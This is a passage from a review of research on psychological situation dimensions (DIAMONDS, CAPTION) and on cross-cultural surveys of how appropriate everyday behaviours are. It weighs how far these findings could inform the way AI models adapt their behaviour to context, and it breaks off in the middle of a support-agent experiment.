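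The researchers explain this with a theory of how moral arguments spread. An argument that a behaviour harms others or is unfair can persuade people with many outlooks, so over time more people move towards its conclusion than away from it. Someone might convince a stranger by saying "don't do that, it's disturbing other people". "I enjoy it" may influence the speaker's own judgement, but people seldom offer it as an argument.

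With only 14 behaviours, a few unusual ones could affect the result considerably. The samples also differ, since the earlier raters were students and the later ones were adults of many ages. Eriksson and colleagues reply that different groups of Americans rate behaviours almost identically today, with correlations of at least .97. This reply is weaker than it looks, because correlations don't measure differences in the level or spread of ratings. If the later raters were more willing to use the bottom of the scale, ratings of already unpopular behaviours would have fallen most, even if opinions had not changed. Comparing the 1974 students with students today would be a better test.

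If the change is real, weights estimated from old ratings will gradually become wrong. A model that learned its norms from 1974 ratings would treat arguing in public as more acceptable than people now do, so a developer would need to collect new ratings from time to time.

### The missing direct test

The obvious next step is to give each situation a DIAMONDS or CAPTION profile and test how well the profiles predict ratings of how appropriate many behaviours are in those situations. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the case for using these taxonomies to predict what people consider appropriate rests on indirect evidence.

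A few studies come close to this test. In a thesis, Sanchez related DIAMONDS scores to what people did, but not to ratings of how appropriate it was. Sanchez also argues that situations high in sociality should count as strong ones, because the people in them share expectations about how to behave. The survey of 33 nations doesn't support this very well, since Gelfand and Lun list parties among the weakest situations in every country. A plausible argument about how a dimension relates to norms can easily be wrong, so the test is worth running.

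*Assessing the Similarity of Injunctive Norm Profiles across Different Social Roles* is closer in one respect, because it examines which behaviours people consider appropriate. It compares social roles in the United States and China, and relates the norms to how close two people are and which has the higher status. It found that the interpersonal situation was important in both countries. Closeness overlaps with Sociality, but status has no counterpart in DIAMONDS or CAPTION, so if status proved important, that would suggest that these taxonomies lack something a specification needs.

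*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 societies and explained differences between situations very well without using situation dimensions. Participants were asked what people would object to in each pairing of a behaviour with a situation. Complaints that the behaviour was inconsiderate or senseless correlated strongly with the situation-specific part of the ratings (r = −.95). But researchers had to ask about laughing in a library to learn that people find it inconsiderate, so the complaints can't provide a rating for a pairing that nobody has asked about. Situation dimensions would be useful because they might provide one.

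Part of the direct test would be easy, because the 2023 American ratings are public and a group of volunteers could give the 15 situations DIAMONDS profiles in an afternoon. But 15 situations are too few to estimate eight weights for each behaviour. Even if random numbers replaced the eight DIAMONDS scores, they would explain, on average, 8 ÷ 14 = 57% of the variance in one behaviour's ratings across the 15 situations. The weights would also not be a much shorter description of the ratings. With a baseline and eight weights each, 37 behaviours need 333 numbers, compared with the 555 average ratings they are meant to replace.

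A convincing test would use several hundred situations. One group of people would supply the profiles and another the appropriateness ratings, so that one person's mood couldn't affect both. Researchers would estimate the weights from some of the situations and predict the ratings in the rest. They should measure how much of the interaction between situation and behaviour the profiles explain in those unseen situations, because a model could get a respectable overall correlation just from average differences between behaviours, such as talking being more appropriate than fighting in most situations. They should also check whether the profiles predict the ratings better than a label such as "funeral" does.

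The dimensions are likely to explain some of the variation in appropriateness ratings. Negativity should help predict when laughing is appropriate, and Duty when playing cards is. The dimensions will probably be worse at predicting the effect of customs such as a minute's silence, or how appropriate behaviour differs between a church and a library.

The list of behaviours matters as much as the list of situations. Only a few of the 37 behaviours in the American study resemble anything a chatbot does, mainly talking, arguing, cursing, flirting and perhaps laughing. A test for AI models should include behaviours such as warning a user, asking a personal question, making a joke and declining to help.

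A rating study for specifying AI behaviour should also cover omissions. Eriksson and colleagues deliberately excluded behaviours that people are obliged to perform, so their ratings mostly concern what is allowed. Drinking water and offering condolences might both score 8 at a funeral, but nobody minds if a guest doesn't drink. When a model writes to a bereaved customer about an unpaid bill, leaving out condolences would be rude. The model can learn this from the ratings only if raters also judge how inappropriate it would be not to offer them.

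## Surveys of appropriateness across societies

Most of the appropriateness ratings described so far came from Americans, but people in almost every country use AI models. If people in Karachi and Wellington disagreed about which situations are strict, developers would need separate norms for each place. Two large surveys suggest that people in different societies mostly agree, although the researchers' choice of situations and behaviours made agreement more likely.

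In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand and colleagues asked 6,823 people in 33 nations to rate 12 behaviours in 15 situations, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated all 180 combinations, such as flirting at a funeral or eating in an elevator. The researchers collected the answers between 2000 and 2003, and about half of the participants were students.

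People in some countries tend to choose the ends of a scale, or to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. To reduce the effect of these habits, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer across the survey from each of their ratings. This could also have removed real differences in strictness, since 180 of the answers were appropriateness ratings, but the results hardly changed without the adjustment. The researchers then averaged each nation's constraint scores for the 15 situations to get an overall score.

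The nations ranked the situations in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of .95 between the rankings, according to Gelfand and Lun. In every nation, job interviews, funerals and libraries were among the strictest situations, and parties, public parks and people's own bedrooms were among the most permissive. The level of constraint differed, however. A public park was much more constraining in Pakistan than in New Zealand, and a library was more constraining in Japan than in Australia. Differences between nations accounted for 31% of the variance in people's overall constraint scores.

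The .95 correlation depends heavily on the extreme situations. In the American data, a job interview and one's own bedroom are about 3.5 points apart on the six-point scale, while the bank, the cinema, the doctor's office and the workplace are within 0.2 points of each other. If another nation ranked those four in reverse order and agreed about the other eleven, its ranking would still correlate .96 with the American one. The survey is therefore good evidence that funerals are stricter than parties everywhere, but not that people everywhere agree on whether a doctor's office is stricter than a workplace.

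### Tight and loose cultures

Gelfand and colleagues call a culture *tight* if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and *loose* if it has weak norms and high tolerance. They measured tightness separately from the ratings of behaviours, by asking people how much they agreed with six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms".

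Pakistan (12.3), Malaysia (11.8) and India (11.0) had the highest tightness scores. Ukraine (1.6), Estonia (2.6) and Hungary (2.9) had the lowest, and the United States scored 5.1. The published scores were multiplied by ten, so Pakistan and Ukraine are only about 1.1 points apart on the original six-point scale.

Situations were more constraining in tighter nations, with a correlation of .55, so tightness accounts for about 30% of the variance in constraint between nations. One sentence in the article is worded the wrong way round, but the reported statistics clearly show this direction. A developer who knew only that a country was tight could estimate roughly how strict its parks and restaurants are, but would do much better with actual ratings of those situations.

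Tightness also differs from collectivism, the strength of people's ties to their own groups. Gelfand (2012) describes Japan as collectivist and tight, Brazil as collectivist and loose, and Germany as individualist and tight. Norway's tightness score of 9.5 is higher than Japan's 8.6. Tightness can also vary within a country. Gelfand suggests that norms may become tight in areas of life that a country considers especially important, such as individual rights in the United States. If so, an AI model that relaxed every norm for American users would wrongly relax some of the norms they care about most.

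Gelfand and colleagues explain tightness as a response to threats. People facing floods, invasion, hunger or disease need to coordinate, and strong norms backed by punishment make that easier. A village that shares a failing well can't tolerate many people who take more than their turn. They tested this explanation against historical and environmental records, controlling for national wealth. Tightness correlated .52 with food deprivation, .47 with vulnerability to natural disasters, .41 with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001, and .36 with the historical prevalence of disease.

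The largest correlation, .77 with population density in the year 1500, comes from only 11 nations. Neighbouring countries tend to share a climate, a history and sometimes a language, so 30 nations provide less evidence than 30 unrelated cases would. Tightness also correlates .47 with autocratic government, and an autocrat can impose strict rules without a threat such as flood or famine. The researchers accept that the causes probably run in both directions. The threat explanation is plausible but far from established, though a developer can use the national differences in norms without knowing their cause.

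### Ninety societies

Twenty years later, Eriksson and colleagues repeated much of the survey on a larger scale. Between July 2023 and May 2024, they asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in ten situations. All ten situations and 12 of the behaviours came from the earlier survey. The new behaviours were resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone.

Each participant rated only a random selection of the 150 situated behaviours. Each one received an average of 5,560 ratings worldwide, but only about 54 within a single society, and sometimes just one. The global mean ratings are therefore much more reliable than those for a single society. The main analyses used 17,288 people in 71 societies, whose data met a deadline the researchers had set in advance.

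Societies again mostly agreed on which situated behaviours were more appropriate than others. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people around the world consider inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms vary far more between situations than between societies.

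How much more the situation matters than the society depends on which situations the researchers compare. Funerals and parties differ greatly, so including both makes the variation between situations large. If the ten situations had all been kinds of shop, differences between societies might have looked more important.

The selection probably favoured agreement in another way. For the 33-nation survey, focus groups in each country discussed possible behaviours and situations, and the researchers kept those that were relevant, easy to translate and unambiguous everywhere. Church, a date and a bar were on Price and Bouffard's original list but not on the final one. This was sensible, because people can't rate a situation they don't recognise, but it removed the situations where cultures might differ most.

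To comply with local ethics reviews, researchers also left out some of the most sensitive questions. The Saudi survey omitted kissing, and the Kuwaiti survey omitted kissing and flirting. Norms are probably strictest where questions were left out, so the remaining data may make societies look more alike than they are.

The participants were young, with an average age of 27, and at least 55% of them were students. Students in different societies may have more in common with each other than older people do. Only about 61% of participants passed the attention checks, but excluding the rest made little difference to the main results on how societies differ. Participants' answers about moral choices such as divorce correlated .72 with those from representative surveys, which is some evidence that the samples were reasonably typical of their societies.

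Agreement about the order of behaviours is useful when a model has no information about where its user lives. The global average should be roughly right about which of two behaviours people would mind more. It can't establish that either is acceptable, because one society may rate everything a point lower than another, and one point separates "somewhat appropriate" (4) from "somewhat inappropriate" (3).

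The agreement is harder to extend to conversations with an AI model. The ten situations are physical and mostly public, and bystanders can see or hear most of the behaviours. The bedroom and the doctor's office, which were in the earlier survey, are not included. People who agree about headphones at a funeral may not agree about whether a chatbot should comment on a user's drinking or take sides in a quarrel with the user's parents.

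### Vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless

To find out why people consider a behaviour inappropriate, Eriksson and colleagues asked some participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of it. Participants could answer that the behaviour was vulgar, was inconsiderate or lacked sense, that there was some other problem, or that no one would disapprove. Each situated behaviour received about 326 answers, and its score for a concern is the share of people who chose that concern.

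| Concern | Example | Share of variance that the behaviour alone does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% |
| Lacks sense | Reading a newspaper at the cinema | 79% |

The percentages measure how much each concern depends on the situation. People find cursing about equally vulgar wherever it happens, so the behaviour alone is nearly enough to predict whether they will find it vulgar. Reading a newspaper makes sense on a bus but not in a dark cinema, so the behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether people will find it senseless. A specification could therefore use nearly the same rule about vulgar language in every situation, but its rules about inconsiderate or senseless behaviour would need much more information about the setting.

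Across the 15 behaviours, the combined share of people who chose "vulgar" or "inconsiderate" as a concern explained 72% of the variance in global average appropriateness ratings. This figure is imprecise because there were so few behaviours.

The researchers then subtracted each behaviour's average from its ratings, leaving only the variation in its appropriateness across situations. This variation had a −.95 correlation with complaints that a behaviour was inconsiderate or senseless, so those two concerns accounted for 89% of it. The variation includes both each situation's general strictness and the interaction between behaviour and situation.

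### Why some societies are more permissive

Societies largely agree about which concern a behaviour raises, but they differ in how much each concern matters. When Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into two halves by their moral values, the concern scores in the two halves correlated .96 for vulgarity, .92 for inconsiderateness and .88 for lacking sense.

The researchers call this moral value individualistic morality, which puts protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. They measured it with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is right to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

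Each additional point was associated with ratings 0.28 higher overall, so the model predicts a difference of 3.2 × 0.28 = 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden. That is nearly enough to turn "somewhat inappropriate" into "somewhat appropriate". Individualistic morality explained 57% of the variation in societies' overall permissiveness.

The extra permissiveness was a little greater for vulgar behaviour and smaller for behaviour that people found inconsiderate. A model with a single strictness setting for each country would leave out these adjustments, but the error would usually be small because they are much weaker than the overall difference.

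The perceived commonness of a situated behaviour also correlated .84 with its rated appropriateness. People may do what others approve of, or approve of what they think others do. Eriksson and colleagues found that people in more individualistic societies rated uncommon behaviours as less appropriate, which accounted for nearly all of their stronger objection to behaviour that lacks sense. If people judge unusual behaviour harshly because it is unusual, early ratings of what AI models do may be too low, and could rise as people get used to it.

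### Changes over twenty years

The two surveys share 12 behaviours and ten situations, so Eriksson and colleagues could compare ratings made about twenty years apart in 22 societies. The table gives the average change on the six-point scale. Ratings for talking, singing and bargaining hardly changed.

| Behaviour | Average change | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |
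| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Listening on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |

These changes are small but consistent, and the fall in the rating for arguing matches the one among Americans over fifty years. A developer who collected ratings of such behaviours today could probably use them for several years.

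After allowing for age and gender, the estimated overall change is only 0.03 points, although the paper's title says that norms have become more permissive. The estimate also depends on which behaviours are included, since the average change for the ten behaviours other than crying and wearing headphones is slightly negative, at −0.04. Crying in public and wearing headphones have become more acceptable, but there is little sign of a general relaxation. With only two surveys, it is impossible to tell whether the changes were gradual or sudden, and differences in how researchers recruited participants may explain some of the changes.

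Behaviour that people find inconsiderate became less acceptable, as the researchers had predicted. Vulgar behaviour also became less acceptable, although they had expected the opposite because they thought purity was losing importance. The researchers suggest that people now see vulgarity as harming others by offending them. Barksdale describes this as a change from "you're embarrassing yourself" to "you're making others uncomfortable" in *We're getting more tolerant*, a commentary for the John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund the study.

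The explanation fits flirting, which may be unwelcome, better than cursing. Eriksson and colleagues mention both as vulgar behaviours that became less acceptable, but the average rating of cursing rose slightly in their table. They proposed the explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

### Judging the act or the setting

Whether an act is inconsiderate or lacks sense depends on both the act and its setting. Laughing in a library is inconsiderate because other people are trying to read, but turning a page there isn't. A DIAMONDS profile describes only the setting, so it can't distinguish the two acts without separate weights for each behaviour.

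On the bereavement website, a joke about his wife's terrible driving may be just right for the widower's eulogy if he has asked for it. An unrequested joke about the same subject could hurt him badly. Negativity is high in both cases, but only the requested joke serves a purpose he has chosen. A model that assessed whom a reply might hurt and what the reply was for would be more likely to tell the two cases apart than one that only scored the situation.

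Situation dimensions could still help to answer those questions. A high score for Intellect suggests that noise will bother people, and a high score for Negativity suggests that a careless remark will hurt more than usual. Such scores would be clues to the concerns, but we would still have to consider the particular act before judging whether it is appropriate.

The concerns may explain the ratings so well only because people name a concern when they already disapprove. The wording of the question makes this a strong objection. According to Eriksson and colleagues, participants had to imagine someone who disapproved, and one of the options was that no one would disapprove.

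Suppose 90 out of 100 people say that no one would disapprove of eating at a party, but only 5 say so about eating in a job interview. Then at most 10 people can name a concern about the party, and up to 95 can for the interview. Even if they chose among the concerns at random, the interview would score higher on all of them, and eating there would presumably also be rated less appropriate. So part of the 89% is probably one measure of disapproval predicting another.

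But the concerns seem to record more than disapproval. If they recorded only disapproval, they should all depend on the situation to a similar extent, whereas the extent ranges from 9% to 79%. Vulgarity and inconsiderateness should also be related to individualistic morality in the same way, but the more individualistic societies were especially lenient about one and less lenient about the other. In the American study of 37 behaviours, answers to neutral questions, such as whether a behaviour was loud or aggressive, still predicted average appropriateness well, although that result concerns only differences between behaviours.

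The distinction between the concerns therefore seems real, but 89% is too high an estimate of how much they explain. It would also be unfair to expect situation dimensions to match that figure, because people can score a setting on Duty or Negativity without anyone mentioning the behaviour or whether someone might disapprove of it. The direct test of DIAMONDS profiles, which has yet to be done, could provide a fairer comparison if researchers also asked another group to estimate how many people each act would disturb in each situation. They could then check whether those estimates or the profiles better predicted the appropriateness ratings.

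## Cross-cultural tests of the situation dimensions

The surveys of appropriateness covered named situations, such as funerals and public parks. They show that societies largely agree about which behaviours suit which situations, but they do not show whether a Duty score of 6 means the same thing in Pakistan as in New Zealand. Psychologists developed most of the situation taxonomies in the United States and Europe, and the taxonomies could fail elsewhere in three ways. Suppose a professor invites a student to dinner at home.

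- *Structure* fails if people in another country distinguish different qualities in situations. Guests there might think mainly about whose honour is at stake, which no DIAMONDS dimension measures.
- *Perception* fails if the same cues lead to different scores. Guests might give the dinner 3 for Duty in one country and 6 in another.
- *Links to behaviour* fail if the same score goes with different behaviour. Guests in both countries might give the dinner 6 for Duty but be talkative in one and quiet in the other.

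A developer would need a different repair for each failure: new dimensions for structure, local thresholds for perception, and local weights for behaviour.

### Whether the same dimensions emerge

*Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* merges the two taxonomies and is one test of their structure outside the West. The participants were 363 employed, college-educated South Koreans aged 25 to 39. Each recalled what they had been doing at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. or 7 p.m. the day before, then rated that situation from 1 to 7 on 60 translated items, 32 for DIAMONDS and 28 for CAPTION.

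In a 2022 analysis of the same sample, Moon checked whether the items fell into the expected groups. The usual measure is the comparative fit index, which is 0 if the expected groups explain the answers no better than assuming the items are unrelated, and 1 if they fit perfectly. It was .92 for the eight DIAMONDS dimensions and .89 for CAPTION's seven. Researchers commonly require at least .90, and stricter ones .95, so DIAMONDS fitted the Korean answers acceptably and CAPTION slightly less well. This kind of test can't show whether another set of dimensions would have fitted better.

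The researchers then averaged each person's answers for each of the 15 dimensions and factor-analysed the averages. They settled on seven domains:

- negativity (Negativity and Deception from DIAMONDS, Adversity and Negative valence from CAPTION)
- tasks (Duty and Intellect)
- positivity (pOsitivity, Positive valence and humOr)
- threats (Mating, and Adversity from DIAMONDS)
- resolution (Complexity and Importance)
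- sociality (Sociality alone)
- typicality (Typicality alone)

The earlier Western factor analysis also produced seven domains, but the matching number is weak evidence. In the later study, only three factors had eigenvalues above 1, which is roughly the variance of a single scale. The researchers kept seven because three factors lumped together situations that seemed distinct, and because the Western study had found seven. Two of the seven domains, sociality and typicality, consist of one original scale each, so the analysis did not combine any scales to form them.

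The contents of the domains also differed somewhat. Duty grouped with Importance in the Western studies but with Intellect in Korea, perhaps because the Korean participants were mostly office workers whose duties involve a lot of thinking. In Korea, CAPTION's Negative valence grouped with its Adversity scale, and the researchers suspect that the Korean translations blurred the difference between the English adjectives. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true even if Koreans and Westerners perceive situations the same way.

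The results matched earlier Western work better when the researchers extracted only three factors, which were negativity, positivity and tasks. They suggest that these three apply universally. One Korean sample answering translated Western questionnaires can't establish that, but it does make the three more credible. Three dimensions would still be too few for most specifications, because they could separate a deadline from a party but not a grieving user from one receiving threats.

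Two Estonian studies found six dimensions. In *Situatsioonide taksonoomia põhilised dimensioonid Eestis*, a student project at the University of Tartu, Leesmaa (2017) analysed the RSQ sorts of 293 students. Six factors described the students' situations better than eight and only partly matched DIAMONDS. One factor, "Helping", has no direct counterpart in DIAMONDS but would be an obvious quality to measure in conversations with an AI assistant.

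Leesmaa also describes an earlier analysis by Elme of 317 Estonian students, which produced six factors as well. They included hostile situations, anxious situations that demand no responsibility, and situations with few limits on behaviour. The last sounds like low situational constraint, which DIAMONDS does not include.

Still, the Estonian results are weak evidence of a cultural difference. Both analyses found six factors, but not the same six, since Elme's list has no factor for helping. The samples were also small for the number of items. The Korean researchers cite a guideline of at least five people per item, which would mean 450 people for the 90 items Leesmaa used.

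Both analyses also used Q-sorts, which creates a technical problem. The quotas give every sort the same total, so any item's position can be worked out from the others. The correlations between items must also average slightly below zero (−1/89, or about −0.01, if all 90 items vary equally). Kuper and colleagues therefore consider factor analysis inappropriate for such data. But the original analysis behind DIAMONDS also started from Q-sorts, so the objection applies to its eight dimensions as much as to the six. The Korean participants used ordinary rating scales, which avoid the problem.

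Taxonomies built from a local language test structure better than an imported questionnaire, which can only regroup the qualities its items already cover. For example, Oreg and colleagues derived six dimensions from Hebrew adjectives, and these also replicated in English. Yang, Read and Miller built a taxonomy from Chinese idioms in 2006, before DIAMONDS existed. Researchers could see which qualities DIAMONDS misses by having Chinese participants score the same situations on both taxonomies.

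### Whether a score means the same thing

Even if the same dimensions emerge in two countries, their scores may not be comparable. The simple factor model now needs one more term:

item score = intercept + loading × factor score + remainder

Measurement invariance comes in degrees. The weakest requires only that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. Comparing how strongly Duty is related to hard work in two countries also requires equal loadings. Comparing average Duty scores requires both equal loadings and equal intercepts, where an item's intercept is the answer people would give if their factor score were zero.

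Suppose the loading is 1 in both countries, but the intercept is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A situation whose true duty is 4.5 then scores 4.5 in the first country and 5.5 in the second. A rule that an AI model should be brief when Duty is above 5 would apply only in the second country, although both users are equally busy. Rules with thresholds therefore need the strictest form of invariance.

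The International Situations Project, which also supplied Wertheimer's South African data, is the main source of cross-cultural evidence on the situation dimensions. Kuper and colleagues used its responses from 15,221 people in 61 countries and Hong Kong. They didn't run the standard invariance tests on the situation scores because those tests rely on factor analysis. In any case, fewer than half of the countries had the 200 participants that such tests are said to need.

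They instead calculated the correlations between items within each country and compared these correlations across countries. If "a job needs to be done" goes with "minor details are important" in Peru, for example, it should also do so in Poland. The average similarity was .71. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled participants between countries at random, so that only chance differences remained, it was .79. A questionnaire that worked the same way in every country would therefore have reached about .79, and the situation items came fairly close.

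The situation scores also did at least as well as the project's other questionnaires. The personality items reached .69 out of a possible .79, and the behaviour items .64 out of .77. Psychologists routinely compare personality scores across countries, and the situation scores are no worse in this respect. But similar correlations are evidence about how items go together, not about intercepts, so these data don't test whether a threshold of 5 would work equally well in every country.

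The RSQ results from Uganda were so unlike those from everywhere else that Kuper and colleagues excluded them. The 93 Ugandan participants answered in English, so a bad translation can't be the reason. Their answers to other questionnaires also looked normal. The cause could be a fault in how they did the sorting task, but researchers haven't identified one. Developers who plan to use situation scores in a new country would be wise to run a small trial there first.

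### Whether people perceive situations alike

Lee, Gardiner and colleagues (2020), in *Situational experience around the world*, compared the situations themselves across 62 countries. The 15,318 participants, mostly students, used 42 languages. Each chose a situation they remembered well from the day before and sorted the 90 RSQ items by how well each item described it. On average, the items that fitted best were "Talking is permitted" and "Social interaction is possible", and the one that fitted worst was "You are being abused or victimized".

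When Lee and colleagues averaged the sorts within each country, the averages were very similar, with a mean correlation of .81 between countries. Individual sorts were much less alike, with a mean correlation of .166 between two people in the same country and .139 between two people in different countries.

These figures may seem to conflict, but they fit together. Because every Q-sort has the same average and spread, the correlation between two countries' average sorts is

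r = n × b ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × w)

where n is the number of people per country, w is the correlation within countries and b is the correlation between them. With 250 people per country, this gives 250 × .139 ÷ (1 + 249 × .166) = .82, almost exactly what the researchers found. One student describes a lecture and another a quarrel, so individuals' sorts have little in common, but averaging over hundreds of people removes most of that variety.

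Differences between countries were also small for individual items, accounting for about 8% of the variance in the item that varied most across countries ("Talking is permitted") and about 1% in the item that varied least ("The situation is rapidly changing"). An AI model can therefore infer very little about a user's situation from their country alone, and should give far more weight to what the user writes.

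But the participants didn't all rate the same situation, so these results don't directly test perception. In more individualistic countries, for example, people described situations that were more enjoyable and demanded less self-control. They may have had more free time, or they may have seen similar evenings differently. Lee and colleagues suggest that objective measures or independent observers could help separate these explanations.

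Because of its quotas, the Q-sort also can't show whether people in one country find every situation more intense than people elsewhere do. Such a difference would make a rule with a fixed threshold unreliable.

A direct test would show people in several countries the same situation. A 2016 study by Kikutani and colleagues, cited by the Korean researchers, came closer to this. It covered Cambodia, Japan, Britain and the United States, and only the American participants said that situations usually considered frightening gave them both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. If that holds more widely, Americans might rate a roller coaster ride high on both pOsitivity and Negativity, while the other groups might rate it high only on Negativity. This result is a hint that perception can differ between countries, though the study measured emotions rather than situation dimensions.

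Some apparent cultural differences have also turned out to be unreliable. In 2016, Guillaume and colleagues compared 20 countries by asking people what they were doing at 7 p.m. the day before. They found that negative characteristics of situations varied more between countries than positive ones. The items that varied most had an average positivity of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.7 for those that varied least. Lee and colleagues found corresponding averages of 5.3 and 5.1, a negligible difference in the opposite direction, and they didn't reproduce the original finding when they looked only at the same 20 countries.

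The two studies also differed on where people's situations were most alike. Japan ranked first out of 20 countries in the earlier study and 56th out of 62 in the later one. Across the 20 countries that both studies covered, the two sets of results correlated at only .03. Participants described a situation from a fixed time in the earlier study and any memorable situation in the later one, which may have contributed to the difference. Given this inconsistency, a developer shouldn't assume from either study that one profile suits nearly everyone in a particular country.

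### Whether the same score goes with the same behaviour

Kuper and colleagues related seven of the DIAMONDS dimensions to three kinds of behaviour that participants reported in the same situation: agency (dominating, working hard, and showing intelligence or ambition), enthusiasm (such as acting playfully) and self-negativity (saying negative things about oneself). They left out Deception because the questionnaire had only one relevant item, which was really about hostility.

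The researchers predicted nine links between dimensions and behaviours, and found all nine in the expected direction. Each coefficient below is the change in behaviour, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the dimension. The last column estimates the range that contains the true coefficient in 80% of countries, assuming that the true coefficients are normally distributed across countries. It applies the researchers' method for a typical link to each link separately.

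| Dimension and behaviour | Average coefficient | Range for 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Duty and agency | .23 | .15 to .31 |
| Intellect and agency | .14 | .06 to .22 |
| Mating and enthusiasm | .05 | .02 to .07 |
| pOsitivity and enthusiasm | .21 | .10 to .31 |
| Negativity and enthusiasm | −.28 | −.37 to −.18 |
| Sociality and enthusiasm | .27 | .14 to .41 |
| Adversity and self-negativity | .16 | .13 to .20 |
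| pOsitivity and self-negativity | −.20 | −.27 to −.14 |
| Negativity and self-negativity | .19 | .11 to .26 |

None of the ranges includes zero, so these links rarely if ever reverse. The link between Adversity and self-negativity was especially steady, with no clear evidence that it differed between countries. This is encouraging because errors about Adversity do a lot of harm, although speaking badly of oneself is only one way people respond to criticism.

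The links between the dimensions and behaviour are modest in every country. The nine coefficients average .19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance in behaviour. A dimension can therefore predict behaviour equally well in Chile and Latvia but still predict any one person's behaviour poorly.

Links that the researchers had not predicted were less dependable. On average, people reported slightly less enthusiasm in situations with more duty (−.06), but this varied a lot between countries. If we again assume a normal distribution, the link would be positive in about a quarter of them. A model that treated busy users as less playful would be right on average but wrong in those countries. This is a failure of the third kind, though the link is weak.

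### Weaker links in collectivistic countries

Kuper and colleagues found that the more collectivistic a country was, the weaker its average link between situations and behaviour (r = −.40). Psychologists have long expected the opposite, because people in collectivistic countries pay more attention to roles and relationships. They also expected situations to matter more in tight cultures, whose strong norms should leave people less room to act as they please, but tightness made little consistent difference.

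Duty predicts agency less strongly in more collectivist countries. The coefficient would be about .27 in a country one standard deviation below the average for collectivism and about .19 in a country one standard deviation above it.

One possible explanation is that situation scores are less accurate in those countries because the items came from the West. Noise in a score weakens its correlation with other measures. If the reliability of the Duty scale fell from .80 in the less collectivistic country to .60 in the more collectivistic one, a coefficient of .27 would drop to .27 × √(.60 ÷ .80) = .23, and this drop would account for about half of the difference. The researchers couldn't check this because the usual reliability formulas don't work for Q-sorts.

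Two results provide some evidence against a measurement explanation. The pattern was similar for single items, so it isn't just the result of scales whose items correlate poorly with each other in some countries. In countries that place a high value on social order, behaviour was also more weakly linked to situations but more strongly linked to personality traits, whereas inaccurate reports of behaviour would have weakened both links. Neither result rules out the possibility that people in some countries find items less relevant or understand them differently.

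Wealth is another possible explanation. The links were stronger in countries with a higher Human Development Index, which combines living standards, life expectancy and education (r = .47). Individualistic countries tend to score higher on this index, so it is hard to tell whether individualism or development matters. The finding also depends partly on how researchers measure collectivism. It reappeared with one alternative measure but not consistently with another. The finding gives good reason to doubt the old prediction, but it does little to justify giving an AI model different weights in collectivistic countries.

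For most purposes, adapting to the individual user should matter more than adapting to the country. Kuper and colleagues note that earlier studies found much larger differences between individuals than between countries in how situations relate to behaviour. Two users in Seoul may differ more in their reactions to the same criticism than the average Korean and the average Dane do.

### What these studies could not detect

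The results from more than 60 countries are not fully independent. Kuper and colleagues analysed data from nearly the same participants as Lee and colleagues, and Leesmaa's students were the project's Estonian sample. A flaw in the project's data could therefore affect all three studies.

Most participants were again students, with an average age of about 22, so the data may understate how much countries differ. Each participant reported only one situation and their own behaviour in it, so the data can't show how one person's behaviour changes between situations, and a participant's mood could have affected both reports. The links between situations and behaviour are about as strong (.19) as in Western diary studies that compared people with themselves (.17), which makes the lack of data on the same person in different situations less worrying.

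A more serious limit is that everyone used the same imported items. The RSQ has one item about whether a matter of honour is at stake and one about whether religion is relevant. The religion item was among those that varied most between countries, but a single item can't form a dimension, however much it matters locally. If people in Amman judge many situations by what they mean for a family's reputation, these data would barely show it. Researchers could interview people about situations in their own words, add any new items this suggests to DIAMONDS, and test them in several countries.

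The Deception dimension is almost untested across cultures. It dropped out of the 62-country analysis, as it had from Wertheimer's, and it merged with other negative qualities in Korea. There is no good evidence that a Deception score means the same thing, or goes with the same behaviour, in different cultures.

These studies also did not measure which behaviours people considered appropriate. A developer writing a specification needs to know whether the weights that connect a situation profile to appropriateness ratings are the same everywhere. Researchers could find out by running the missing direct test of situation profiles in ten countries at once, with the same situations and ordinary rating scales in each. If Negativity made jokes less appropriate to a similar degree in all ten, a developer could use one set of weights and adjust only the overall level of strictness. If the weights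 differed, the developer would need separate ratings from each country, and the dimensions would save much less work.

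## Experiments that use or bypass situation dimensions in AI systems

A developer has reason to put situation dimensions in a specification only if they make a model behave better. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2021) reports an early experiment that tested a small part of this, using an imaginary agenda assistant that advises a busy user which of two clashing meetings to attend. The 278 participants, recruited online, each named five people they knew and described each relationship, including the other person's role and rank, how long they had known each other and how formal they were together.

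The participants then read descriptions of eight invented meetings with people from their lists, such as a weekly meeting at which they hoped to get feedback on a project. They rated each meeting's priority from 1 to 7 and scored it on the DIAMONDS dimensions from 1 to 6. The researchers trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the resulting 2,224 meetings and tested it on the other 20%.

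| What the model used to predict priority | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Facts about the relationship and the meeting | 1.35 |
| Participants' own DIAMONDS scores | 0.98 |
| DIAMONDS scores computed from the facts | 1.37 |

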